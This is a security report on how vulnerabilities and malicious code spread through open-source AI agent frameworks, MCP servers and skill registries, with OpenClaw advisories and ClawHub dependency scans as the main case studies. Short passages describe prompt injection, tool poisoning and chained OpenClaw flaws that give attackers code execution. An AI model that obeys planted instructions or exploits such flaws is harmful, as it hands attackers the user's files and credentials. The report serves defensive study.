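# How known vulnerabilities spread through open-source agent frameworks and skill marketplaces

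## Agent frameworks, skills and the registries that distribute them

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks, and can take actions such as reading files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. The model only produces text, and an agent framework is the software that turns that text into action. The framework sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns the name of a tool and the input for it, and the framework runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the task is finished. LangChain is an open-source programming library for building agents, and Langflow is a visual editor for the same purpose. OpenClaw is a ready-made open-source agent that people install on their own computers. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programmers.

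An agent becomes more useful as it gains access to more data and services. By the time *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious OpenClaw skills, was published, thousands of people had connected OpenClaw to workplace chats, personal data, financial accounts and social media. Extensions provide much of this access, and anyone can write one.

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that helps an agent do a particular kind of task. It might explain how a company formats its monthly sales report and include a script that draws the chart. Large firms publish skills for their own products. AWS maintains 138 and Google 92, according to *@skills* (2026). Far more come from individuals and small projects.

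An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A server might let an agent query a database or book meetings, for example. The framework gives the model the server's descriptions of its tools and executes the calls that the model selects. Some servers run on the user's machine, and others are accessed over the internet.

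### What a skill folder contains

According to *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 as an open specification that any agent can support. A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, this file opens with front matter, a short block of structured fields that must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The instructions follow in ordinary prose, with no set format. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates. Authors can add a licence, a note on what the skill needs to run, and a list of tools the agent may use without asking. The format has no dedicated field for dependencies, and a version number can appear only as optional metadata.

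Many skills contain only text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, collected every skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public catalogue, in March 2026 and found executable code in 44.3% of them. An agent may still run an installation command that it reads in a text-only skill's SKILL.md.

### From installation to use

Installing a skill mostly means copying its folder to a directory where the agent looks for skills. This directory varies by agent, and *@skills* counts 54 install directories for the SKILL.md format. OpenClaw's install command puts the folder in the agent's workspace or in a shared directory visible to all agents on the machine. Users can install skills from ClawHub, skills.sh (another catalogue), a Git repository or a local folder.

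At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a short chunk of text). When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's whole SKILL.md, and it opens the other files only if it needs them. The agent's choice of skill is probabilistic, and Destefanis and colleagues point out that no compiler or type checker verifies it.

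If the instructions call for a script, SKILL.md usually gives the command with blanks, which the agent fills in from the user's request or from a web page, email or document it has just read. The framework then runs the command on the user's machine and returns the output to the model. The script often also needs a package (a published bundle of reusable code), which the user or the agent has to install.

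The script runs with the user's permissions. It can open any file the user can open, reach the same network, and use passwords and access keys the user has left on the machine. A sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, can limit what it can reach. OpenClaw's *Skills* documentation page warns users to treat third-party skills as "untrusted code", read them before enabling them, and prefer sandboxed runs for risky tools. OpenClaw also lets users restrict which skills an agent sees, but the same page notes that this restriction does not limit what the agent can do in the shell, the program that executes typed commands.

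Local MCP servers have much the same reach. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), the server's code runs with the user's credentials, network position and file system. Setting one up also means running commands on the user's machine. The protocol standard *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) therefore requires the client, the agent's side of the connection, to obtain explicit consent before it executes any of them. A remote server runs on its operator's hardware and cannot read the user's disk directly, but it can act on any account the user has given it access to.

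### Registries: who holds the files

A registry, or marketplace, is a public catalogue from which people install software by name. The oldest relevant ones are npm, for JavaScript packages, and PyPI, for Python packages. Many skills and MCP servers rely on these two registries, which store the packages themselves.

ClawHub also hosts the files for skills and plugins (packaged extensions for OpenClaw), and each release creates a new version record that cannot be changed, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. Anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can upload, and OpenClaw's *ClawHub* describes automated checks on what they publish.

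The other two skill catalogues mainly point to the code-hosting site GitHub. Vercel, a web-hosting company, launched skills.sh as a directory and leaderboard. Its install tool fetches skills from GitHub and anonymously reports each installation, and the leaderboard ranks skills by these reports. skills.sh's *Documentation* mentions routine security audits but does not guarantee any skill's quality or security. SkillsMP is an independent community project whose software regularly copies new and changed listings from public GitHub repositories, according to SkillsMP's *Claude Skills Marketplace*.

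The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project opened a preview of its server registry in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Each entry gives a server's name, where to find it and how to start it. The registry doesn't store the server's code. An entry either points to a package in npm, PyPI or Docker Hub (a store of ready-to-run software images) or gives the address of a remote server.

These catalogues have grown fast. SkillsMP listed more than 700,000 skills in May 2026, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026). *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillsMP indexed more than 4 million SKILL.md files by November. ClawHub grew from 48,682 skills in March to more than 85,000 in November.

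| Registry | What it lists | Where the files are | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | OpenClaw skills and plugins | On ClawHub | Over 85,000 skills, November 2026 (Chen and colleagues) |
| skills.sh | Skills for many agents | On GitHub | Over 90,000 skills, May 2026 (*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*) |
| SkillsMP | Skills for many agents | On GitHub | Over 4 million SKILL.md files, November 2026 (Chen and colleagues) |
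| MCP registry | MCP servers | In npm, PyPI or Docker Hub, or on a remote server | 21,643 servers, August 2026 (Kraishan) |

These counts are approximate. The May survey listed ClawHub at "40k+", below the full count from two months earlier, so the survey's figure for skills.sh may also be out of date. Destefanis and colleagues found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files on public GitHub in July 2026, and 50.5% of them were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the collection. SkillsMP also draws on public GitHub, so its count of millions presumably includes many of the same duplicates.

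### Vulnerable and malicious

A known vulnerability is an unintended flaw that someone has described publicly. Most receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a shared identifier for the flaw. An advisory describes the flaw, lists the affected versions and, if a fix exists, gives the version that contains it. The Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database gathers advisories on open-source packages into one format, so a scanner can check software against all of them.

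A dependency is anything a piece of software needs to work. A skill can depend on a package, another skill or an outside service such as an MCP server. Dependencies can have their own dependencies, called transitive dependencies. A lock file records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency, so that later installations use the same versions and a scanner can look them up.

Prompt injection is an attack particular to agents. An attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as though they came from the user. This can give the attacker access through an ordinary flaw. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only some of the content the agent processes and cannot tamper with the skill, the registry or the user's request.

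A malicious package or skill differs from a vulnerable one because somebody wrote or altered it to harm its users. Finding it requires evidence of harmful behaviour, while finding a vulnerability requires tracing how data moves through honestly written code and checking its dependencies. Users of a vulnerable skill need an update, but users of a malicious one need to remove it and replace any password or key it could have read. A vulnerable skill does no harm until an attacker's input reaches the flaw, so the number of skills that contain a known flaw can be much larger than the number that an attacker can exploit.

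Published headline figures often combine deliberate attacks with accidental flaws. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 MCP servers for eight classes of problem and flagged 15.2% of the servers for at least one. One class, tool poisoning, consists of hidden instructions in a tool's description that steer the model. Others, such as a dependency with no fixed version or a network port open without a login, usually result from carelessness. When Kraishan checked 294 of the alerts by hand, only 56% proved real. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) labels skills "high-risk" if they bundle executable files, pre-approve tools or instruct the agent to take risky actions. Many useful skills do the same, and Seddik states that the flags mark capability, not malice. Advisory databases also mix the two categories. Li and colleagues had to set aside three advisories that concerned malicious releases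 rather than vulnerable versions.

### One skill, one package, one copy

Suppose a developer, Dana, publishes a skill on ClawHub that reads PDF invoices and adds up the totals. The skill consists of a SKILL.md file and a short Python script, which needs a PyPI package to open PDFs. SKILL.md tells the agent to install version 2.1 of that package. Two months earlier, the package's maintainers had warned in an advisory that a specially made PDF can make version 2.1 run an attacker's code, and that version 2.2 fixes this. Dana missed the advisory. Her script also inserts the invoice's file name into a shell command without checking it, a second flaw that nobody has noticed yet.

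A month later Omar, who collects useful skills, copies the folder into his GitHub repository, and SkillsMP lists his copy. Anyone who installs the skill from either place gets both flaws. An attacker may be able to exploit them just by sending an invoice.

Then a user reports the problem in the script. Dana fixes it, changes the package to version 2.2 and publishes a new release on ClawHub. People who installed her skill from ClawHub get the fix when they run the update command, and until then they keep the old folder. Even after an update, version 2.1 of the package stays on the machine until a person or the agent follows the new installation instruction.

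People who installed Omar's copy are worse off because OpenClaw's update command covers only skills that came from ClawHub. They would have to reinstall, which would fetch Omar's unchanged folder, and Omar may not know that a fix exists. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recounts complaints from Claude Code users about the same problem, in which skills circulate as snapshots that lose their original repository, path and version.

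The advisory does not help much either, because it names the package and not Dana's skill. A scanner could connect the two through a dependency file, but Dana mentioned the package only in her instructions. Li and colleagues found that most skills on ClawHub also have neither of the two standard files in which Python and JavaScript projects list their packages.

Dana's mistakes were honest, but the same channels can carry malice. Somebody could publish a near-copy of her skill under a similar name, or take over her account and release a harmful version to people who already trust her. Flawed or malicious code can reach a user by any of these routes:

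1. a framework or MCP server that people go on running after its flaw has become public;
2. an outdated package in an agent project or a skill, like Dana's PDF package;
3. a package or service that a skill inherits from another skill;
4. a copied skill that misses the fix, like Omar's;
5. a lookalike name, or a name that a language model made up and an attacker then registered;
6. a skill that its author wrote to do harm, or a trusted one whose releases an attacker has hijacked;
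7. a change that the publisher makes after somebody has reviewed the skill or server.

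## Flaws in agent frameworks and tool servers, and how quickly users update

A flaw in an agent framework affects everyone who runs it, whatever skills they have installed. The framework controls who may give the agent instructions, which commands need approval and what a sandbox can access. A mistake in one of these checks can expose the user's whole machine to attackers until the user installs a fixed version.

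### OpenClaw's advisories

OpenClaw is the best-documented example. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. It was renamed OpenClaw on 29 January 2026, and advisories began to appear two days later. By late April it had more than 360,000 GitHub stars (Li, Shu and colleagues, *ASTELD*, 2026).

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified the 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February. Another 150 were filed by the end of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and the other 247 came between March and mid-April. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 602 advisories by 15 May.

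More recent totals come from third-party trackers, which count CVE numbers. vuln.today's *Openclaw* page listed 695, the newest dated 30 September 2026, and Radical Notion lists 680. These totals are not directly comparable with the advisory count, because many advisories receive a CVE number late or never. Gooding (2026) noted in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* that OpenClaw had published over 200 advisories within three weeks of going viral and that only some had CVE numbers. The trackers also include flaws in ClawHub and in OpenClaw's companion program for Windows.

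Suwansathit and colleagues assigned each advisory to one of the parts of OpenClaw that handle a request. For example, when a coworker messages someone's agent on Slack, a channel adapter, the part that connects OpenClaw to Slack, checks whether the coworker is on the list of permitted senders. A central server called the gateway then passes the message to the agent. If the model asks to run a shell command, a policy check compares the command with an approved list. The command then runs either directly on the machine or in a container, a type of sandbox.

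| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and passes messages between the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | Connect messaging services and check who sent each message | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which shell commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out the tool calls that the model requests | 69 | 14.7% |
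| Container boundary | Confines tools to a sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugin and skill distribution | Installs and loads extensions | 28 | 6.0% |
| Four smaller categories | Include the text that the model reads and the link to the model's provider | 17 | 3.6% |

A few design decisions account for many of these entries. OpenClaw had 15 separate channel adapters, each with its own sender check based on details that senders can change on the messaging service. The command policy was based on the text of each command, although the same command can be written in many ways. The strength of OpenClaw's sandbox depended on the settings of the underlying container software.

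Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to the fact that OpenClaw has no single place where it decides whom and what to trust. Trust is checked separately in each part, so flaws in different parts can combine. In one case, the researchers combined the flaws from three advisories, each rated moderate or high, into a complete attack that could let someone without a login run code on the user's machine. Fixing one part at a time does not remove this weakness.

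Zhang and colleagues examined the code behind 446 of the 602 advisories. They excluded 130 because they could not trace the fix to a particular code change, and another 26 because there was no JavaScript or TypeScript to scan. The severity ratings in the advisories were critical for 12 of the 446, high for 134, medium for 250 and low for 50. Faulty permission checks were the most common type of flaw, with 77 cases. There were 31 cases of path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder, and 30 of command injection, the mistake in Dana's invoice script. Similar mistakes occur in all kinds of software, but here the faulty program runs with the user's permissions.

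### The September 2026 audit

Trail of Bits, a security firm, later audited OpenClaw under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme in which security engineers review findings before they reach a project's maintainers. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of OpenClaw's own report, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities: 2 high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 fixed every issue that needed action.

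Several of the flaws again concerned permissions. Some limits did not carry over from one step of an agent's task to the next. In other cases OpenClaw checked one resource and then acted on another, or a long-running agent kept access that its owner had withdrawn.

The absence of critical findings among the 24 later advisories is weak evidence that the code has improved. Only 12 of the 446 earlier advisories were critical, and at that rate a batch of 24 would contain none about half the time. The drop in high-severity findings, from 134 of 446 (30%) to 2 of 24 (8%), is stronger evidence, though the comparison assumes that both sets of ratings used the same standard.

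The auditors were outsiders, but the sponsor was not neutral. SecurityWeek reports that Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and that OpenAI gives the OpenClaw Foundation money and technical help.

### Flaws in other language-model software

Similar mistakes turn up well beyond OpenClaw. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's advisory database by keyword for software related to large language models (LLMs). They found 295 advisories, covering 133 packages, published between January 2025 and January 2026. The sample ends just as OpenClaw's advisories begin. Of the 133 packages, 84 exist mainly to run or coordinate language models, 16 often support such systems, and 33 have little to do with them.

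The most frequent flaw was code injection, in which an attacker's input runs as code, with 24 cases. Unsafe deserialisation had 22 cases. It occurs when a program rebuilds stored data into working objects without checking it, which can also let an attacker run code. Two categories of command injection had 22 and 19 cases. Shifat and colleagues found no type of coding error specific to language models.

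They also labelled 100 of the advisories by hand, using a list of LLM risks from OWASP, a security non-profit. Of these, 44 involved flawed components and integrations ("supply chain" in OWASP's list), 20 involved excessive freedom for the model to act and 18 involved prompt injection. Ten combined prompt injection with excessive freedom to act, so planted text could trigger an ordinary coding error through a tool call.

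When Shifat and colleagues collected their data, 59 of the 296 entries for these flaws, or about one in five, were unresolved, so users had no fixed version to update to. This was true of 10 of the 22 entries for Go packages. (The entries are counted by package ecosystem and add up to one more than the number of advisories.)

### MCP servers on the open internet

Many MCP servers accept connections from anyone. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources in July 2026, including package registries, code repositories and internet-wide scans, for servers on the public internet. Padilla sent each candidate the protocol's opening message and, over four rounds, confirmed 640 servers that answered correctly. Of these, 414 could be tested further. The rest had gone offline, rejected the tests or sent malformed replies.

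Padilla's software ran up to 34 kinds of test on each server. Padilla then checked the strongest findings by hand, which left 68 reportable vulnerabilities. One server, which fetched web pages on request, could be made to request access credentials from its cloud provider's internal service. The maintainer fixed this by limiting the server to approved sites. Another server passed search terms to its database unchecked. At the time of writing, 19 of the 68 advisories were public and 49 were under embargo to give maintainers time to respond.

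Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way for one service to grant limited access to another, though some of these used a fixed password or key instead. In the one round for which Padilla gives the number of servers that let anyone use their tools without credentials, 106 of 464 (23%) did.

Padilla also counted 687 tools across the 640 servers that offered to run shell commands without a login. This count relied on the tools' names and descriptions, so some may do less than described. Padilla carried out the study alone and has not yet measured how often the automated tests raise false alarms. The 68 hand-checked vulnerabilities are therefore firmer evidence than the larger automated counts.

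Padilla blames MCP's defaults. Its designers expected most servers to run on the user's own machine, where the operating system blocks access by outsiders. Support for internet connections came later, and the usual setup tool still creates servers that don't require a login.

### Exposed and vulnerable are different counts

An installation is exposed if strangers can reach it over the internet, and vulnerable if it runs an affected version with settings that leave the flaw open. Headline figures for vulnerable installations are often counts of all exposed ones.

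Padilla traces the figure of "over 21,000" MCP servers to a search on 1 May 2026 using Censys, a service that scans the whole internet. The search counted reachable services that Censys had identified as MCP, but did not test any for flaws.

Estimates of OpenClaw's exposure vary more. In April 2026 the security firm Cyera disclosed four flaws in OpenClaw, the worst rated 9.6 out of 10. ClawSpiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) reports that the flaws left about 245,000 servers open to attack, but does not name the scan behind that number. The number is best read as an estimate of how many OpenClaw servers were reachable. Citing other reports, Li, Shu and colleagues give separate figures for instances that were exposed (more than 500,000), at risk (more than 30,000) and exploitable (more than 15,000). If these figures are roughly right,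 about 3% of exposed instances were exploitable.

Some flaws also require unusual settings. One flaw on vuln.today's list lets an agent start programs on another machine, but only if the user has enabled the Google Meet plugin, linked a Chrome browser on that machine and permitted the command involved.

An installation can also be vulnerable without being exposed to the internet. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes CVE-2026-25253, which affected versions before 2026.1.29. A crafted link could make OpenClaw connect to an attacker's server and send its access token, and the attacker could then take control of the agent and run code on the machine. Because the user's browser started the connection, the flaw could affect computers that an internet scan would not find.

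### From a fix to an installed update

After maintainers release a fix, an advisory describes the flaw, a CVE number may follow, and security scanners begin to raise alerts. Many users learn that they need to update only after these steps.

Three OpenClaw flaws recorded in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, show part of this delay: *CVE-2026-28475* (2026), *CVE-2026-41404* (2026) and *CVE-2026-53825* (2026). The gaps below assume that OpenClaw's version numbers in early 2026 are release dates, as they appear to be.

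| Flaw | Type of problem | Fixed in version | CVE published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-28475 | Response times could reveal information about a secret | 2026.2.13 | 5 March | 20 days |
| CVE-2026-41404 | Faulty permission check | 2026.3.31 | 28 April | 28 days |
| CVE-2026-53825 | A user with limited rights could read local files | 2026.4.7 | 12 June | 66 days |

Between the release of a fix and the publication of its CVE, anyone can compare the old and new code and work out the flaw. GitHub's advisory may already be public, but a scanner that relies on CVE numbers won't flag it yet. Users who wait for an alert may stay exposed for weeks longer than those who install every new release.

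There is little sign so far that attackers have used OpenClaw's flaws on a large scale. According to Radical Notion, none of them is in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Working attack code is public for 40 of the 680 flaws. Their absence from the catalogue is only mildly reassuring, because it includes only flaws with reliable evidence of exploitation, and attacks on personal computers are easy to miss.

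None of these counts measures the share of installations that still run an old version. Measuring that would take repeated scans that record each server's version before and after a fix. The scans would still cover only servers reachable from the internet, and the many copies on home and office computers could be better or worse maintained.

Padilla's repeated scans come closest to measuring how quickly users update, and they show why a single scan can mislead. Of 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later, but only 9 of the 41 with the most severe findings had. Padilla infers that the riskiest servers tend to stay online, perhaps because people depend on them. A missing server may have been repaired, moved or shut down, so a drop in the number of vulnerable servers does not show that operators are installing fixes.

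### What slows updating

Most copies of OpenClaw are self-hosted, so each user has to install each fix. By contrast, according to vuln.today, the operators of the ClawHub registry fixed a flaw on its public website on 11 September 2026, which immediately protected everyone who used the site. The flaw had let any signed-in user read parts of restricted skills. Organisations that run their own copy of ClawHub remain vulnerable until they install the new code.

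OpenClaw's advisories averaged about six a day between 31 January and 15 April, so a user who updated in mid-February would have been out of date again within days. Projects that pin OpenClaw to one exact version avoid surprise changes, but they also miss every fix until someone changes the version number. A long-term support release makes updating easier because it receives fixes without new features. OpenClaw released the audit's fixes in both its newest version and a long-term support version.

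Some software no longer has anyone to update it. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,060 valid MCP servers from six catalogues in 2025. Developers had updated 40.9% of them within the previous 90 days, and 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year.

The 21.9% figure for inactive servers may not measure how many developers had abandoned working MCP servers. The protocol was only about a year old when the study appeared, so a project untouched for more than a year would have stopped changing before MCP existed or within weeks of its launch. The figure probably includes older repositories that the catalogues list as servers. Padilla's experience of reporting flaws is more direct evidence. Some developers fixed a problem within 24 hours, and others did not reply for weeks. A few had abandoned the code while the server was still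 running.

Derivatives add another delay. Li, Shu and colleagues found more than 50 projects based on OpenClaw, and each one that includes OpenClaw's code has to add the fixes itself, because its users cannot simply install OpenClaw's new version. The Linux distribution NixOS, which packages OpenClaw for its users, has a similar task. It tracks which of its packaged versions each flaw affects, including a bypass that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.6.6. A small project without such a tracker could easily miss a fix. Its developers would find the 130 advisories that Zhang and colleagues could not connect to a code change especially hard to handle, because they would not know which change to copy.

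An up-to-date installation can still have weak settings. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Register. The release also added a protected store for passwords and keys but does not encrypt them on disk. Users who update but leave the sandbox off get the release's fixes without a protection that could limit the damage from the next flaw.

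### Poor code or close scrutiny

The number of advisories depends partly on how hard people look for flaws, and people began searching OpenClaw almost immediately. Within a couple of weeks, the security company AISLE had used its AI system to find the flaws behind 15 of the first 73 advisories, and it described itself as their largest single source.

AI systems are finding flaws in long-established software too. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes a search of 25 projects by Anthropic's Claude. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the programme's first week. One maintainer told Trail of Bits that the programme found nine more vulnerabilities in four days in a project that had already been through an audit and many AI reviews. Some projects may therefore have few advisories because few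 people have looked for flaws in them.

Such searches also produce false alarms and add to maintainers' work. External security firms reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's (2026) findings and confirmed 94.2%, but Anthropic warns that the reports it sent without outside review may include false positives. Maintainers were fixing flaws far more slowly than Anthropic was finding them. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 629, though many of the reports may have been recent.

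OpenClaw also publishes advisories for narrow problems. GitLab's *GHSA-275c-xpvc-jgfw* (2026) describes a flaw that could let OpenClaw keep accepting an old secret for Slack or Zalo messages after the user had reloaded the settings. An attacker would need the old secret to exploit it. Two thirds of the 446 advisories that Zhang and colleagues studied were of medium or low severity. Leaving such flaws out would shorten a project's list of advisories without making the project safer.

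OpenClaw's advisory count reflects flaws in its design as well as close scrutiny. The same mistake about senders' identities recurred across its channel adapters, and its command policy failed repeatedly for one underlying reason. The count alone is therefore not enough to tell whether OpenClaw is less secure than other frameworks.

A fair comparison of several frameworks would give the same auditors the same tools and the same amount of time on each, then compare the severity of the flaws they found and the number relative to the amount of code. It would also help to know when developers wrote the faulty code. If new advisories mostly concern old code, and a constant search effort finds fewer flaws each month, the project is clearing a backlog. If recent code keeps introducing the same kinds of flaws, the cause is more likely the way the project is built.

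Zhang and colleagues partly tested whether the flaws repeat. They wrote scanning rules based on 229 advisories published before April 2026, then tried them on 217 published later. Without the new rules, two standard scanners flagged the right file for 21.7% and 13.8% of the later flaws. With them, the figures rose to 66.8% and 75.1%, which suggests that later flaws often resembled earlier ones. The test was generous because it counted any alert in a file changed by the fix as a success. The researchers also ran their rules on OpenClaw's code from June and checked 50 alerts by hand, of which only 6 were real.

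## Outdated packages in agent projects and skills

Updating an agent framework does not update the packages that came with its skills. Someone can run the newest version of OpenClaw and still have an old PDF package from a skill. Security tools look for such packages by comparing version numbers, so they depend on authors listing versions in a machine-readable form.

### How a scanner matches versions to advisories

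Suppose Dana had listed version 2.1 of her package in requirements.txt, the file where Python projects usually list their dependencies. OSV-Scanner, a free program from Google, would read the file and look up the package's name and version in the OSV database. The advisory lists version 2.1 as affected and 2.2 as fixed, so the scanner would alert her. The match can be exact because OSV advisories identify affected releases by the registries' own version numbers or by individual code changes, as *Getting to know the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format* (Chang and Catlin, 2023) explains. According to Google's *OSV-Scanner* page, the program sends the database package names, versions and file hashes, but no source code.

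The scanner can also check the PDF package's own dependencies if there is a lock file. Otherwise, it has to work out which versions an installer would choose and then look those up, as Google's *Supported Languages and Lockfiles* describes for Java projects.

Dana named her package only in SKILL.md, which OSV-Scanner does not read, so the scanner would find nothing. Other authors list a package by name alone, or accept any version above a minimum. For Python, OSV-Scanner then picks a version at the time of the scan, which may differ from the one a user got by installing the skill a month earlier.

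When a project or skill doesn't specify a package's version, the installer normally fetches the newest release, which often contains the fix. But if an older copy is already on the machine, the installer may keep it.

Applications that rely on MCP servers are even harder to scan. According to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), they have no standard configuration file. The most common file name, mcp.json, appears in only 30.7% of the repositories that configure their servers in a file. There is also no vulnerability database for MCP servers, so a scanner that found an application's servers would have no database to check them against.

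### Known flaws in ClawHub skills

Li and colleagues ran OSV-Scanner on their March 2026 copy of ClawHub, but the tool could check only the small share of skills with a suitable dependency file.

| ClawHub skills, March 2026 | Number | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| All skills | 48,682 | 100% |
| Contain executable code | 21,580 | 44.3% |
| Have a Python requirements file or an npm lock file | 3,188 | 6.5% |
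| Have dependencies that resolve to specific versions | 3,128 | 6.4% |
| Use a version with a known CVE | 1,555 | 3.2% |

Li and colleagues report that 49.6% of the skills that list specific package versions use a version with a known CVE. These 1,555 skills make up 3.2% of the whole catalogue.

The 49.6% figure covers only skills that list package versions, a small and unusual group, so it does not mean that half of ClawHub is vulnerable. Many of the other skills are plain text and may need no packages, and those that name a package without a version will often get its newest release.

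The 3.2% figure counts as clean every skill that the scanner could not check, so some of the other 96.8% may be unsafe. The unchecked skills include 2,966 that use npm but have no lock file, or 69.6% of all npm skills. For a registry that wants to know how often a check of listed versions would raise an alert, the relevant figure is 49.6%. For someone who picks a skill at random, 3.2% is roughly the minimum risk.

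The share of affected skills barely depends on versions the scanner had to choose. It was 50.7% when Li and colleagues counted only exact pins and lock files. Skill authors had pinned only 22.8% of the flagged versions. The rest were transitive dependencies in lock files or versions the scanner picked for a bare package name.

Of the affected skills, 45.7% had one to five advisories, but 34 skills had more than 50. About 31% of the advisories were rated high or critical. However, input handled by an agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills, so attackers could exploit few of these flaws.

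### Born vulnerable

The advisory about Dana's PDF package was two months old when she published her skill. Li and colleagues call a skill "born vulnerable" if at least one flaw in its dependencies was already public on the day the skill first appeared. Of the 1,555 affected skills, 1,217 (78.3%) were born vulnerable. When they counted only versions that authors had pinned, the figure was 435 of 762 (57.1%).

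The lower figure is a better measure of authors' own choices. A skill counts as born vulnerable if even one of its flaws was public before the skill was, however many newer flaws it has. When each skill-CVE pair is counted separately, 58.5% of the flaws were public before the skill was.

The median born-vulnerable combination involved a CVE that had already been public for 676 days. In 98.6% of cases where the advisory was already public, a fixed release also existed on publication day. Authors could therefore nearly always have chosen a safer version, although some would have had to adapt their code to it.

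*Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees in the NPM Ecosystem* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analysed more than a million npm packages and 815 CVEs, using data up to the end of 2020. It found that 93% of vulnerabilities had entered other packages' dependency trees (all their direct and transitive dependencies) before anyone discovered them. For 87%, a fixed version came out before the vulnerability became public.

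This difference in timing affects how flaws get fixed. When someone discloses a flaw in a package that is already in use, the new advisory and release prompt people to act. Many npm packages also accept a range of versions of their dependencies, so a fresh installation can pick up the fix automatically. For a born-vulnerable skill, the advisory and the fix are already old when the skill is published, and nothing new alerts the author to them.

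ClawHub's age probably explains part of the contrast with npm. OpenClaw itself was only about four months old in March 2026, so there had been little time for people to find new flaws in packages that skills already used. The born-vulnerable share may therefore fall as the catalogue ages, even if authors become no more careful. The 93% and 78.3% figures are also not directly comparable, because the first is a share of vulnerabilities and the second is a share of skills. The 58.5% figure allows a closer comparison, and it is still far above the 7% of npm vulnerabilities that were already known when they entered a dependency tree.

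Python and npm packages also differ within ClawHub. Most of the vulnerable Python pins were already out of date when the skill came out. Only 14.6% were the newest release, compared with 43.1% of the pins without known flaws. For npm packages the two shares were close (53.6% and 58.0%), which suggests that the advisory usually appeared after the author had created the lock file.

### One package list in forty skills

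Most of the vulnerable Python pins come from five people. Python's installer, pip, has a command that lists every package in the current environment with its exact version, which is useful for recreating a whole setup. If the author runs it in the operating system's environment, the list also includes packages unrelated to the project.

Five authors published lists of this kind with their skills, and they account for 1,158 of the 1,350 vulnerable exact pins (85.8%). One author copied the same 127-line list into 40 skills, which produced 1,092 of those pins, or about 27 per copy.

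Anyone who installs from that list gets 127 packages for a skill that may need only a few. If the skill shares an environment with other software, the exact pins can also make pip replace newer copies the user already has. The skill's author probably never considered most of these versions individually. Li and colleagues advise authors to list only the packages their code uses directly and check them before publishing.

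This one list has little effect on the share of affected skills, which would fall from 49.6% to about 49% without those 40 skills. Figures that count individual flaws are more sensitive to long lists, because a skill with dozens of old packages counts dozens of times. The median of 676 days is one of these figures, so a few long lists may have raised or lowered it.

### Few repairs after six months

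Six months after the first snapshot, Li and colleagues fetched the current dependency files of the 1,279 affected skills still on ClawHub and rescanned them with the same version of the scanner. They could determine the status of 16,153 combinations of skill and advisory. The advisory still applied in 88.7% of these, and the skill's author had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7%. The remaining 9.6% presumably disappeared for other reasons. For example, a later scan may pick a newer version of a package that the author listed without a version.

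Many authors were still working on their skills but left the package list unchanged. By then, 55% of the affected skills had released a new version, compared with 43% of all skills, so abandonment does not explain the lack of repairs. Long lists weigh heavily in the 1.7% figure too, so the share of skills with at least one repair could be higher.

npm offers a rough comparison. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that new releases can eventually clear 90% of vulnerable dependencies from npm's dependency trees, after about a year on average. Six months is half that time, but at npm's pace far more than 1.7% would probably have gone.

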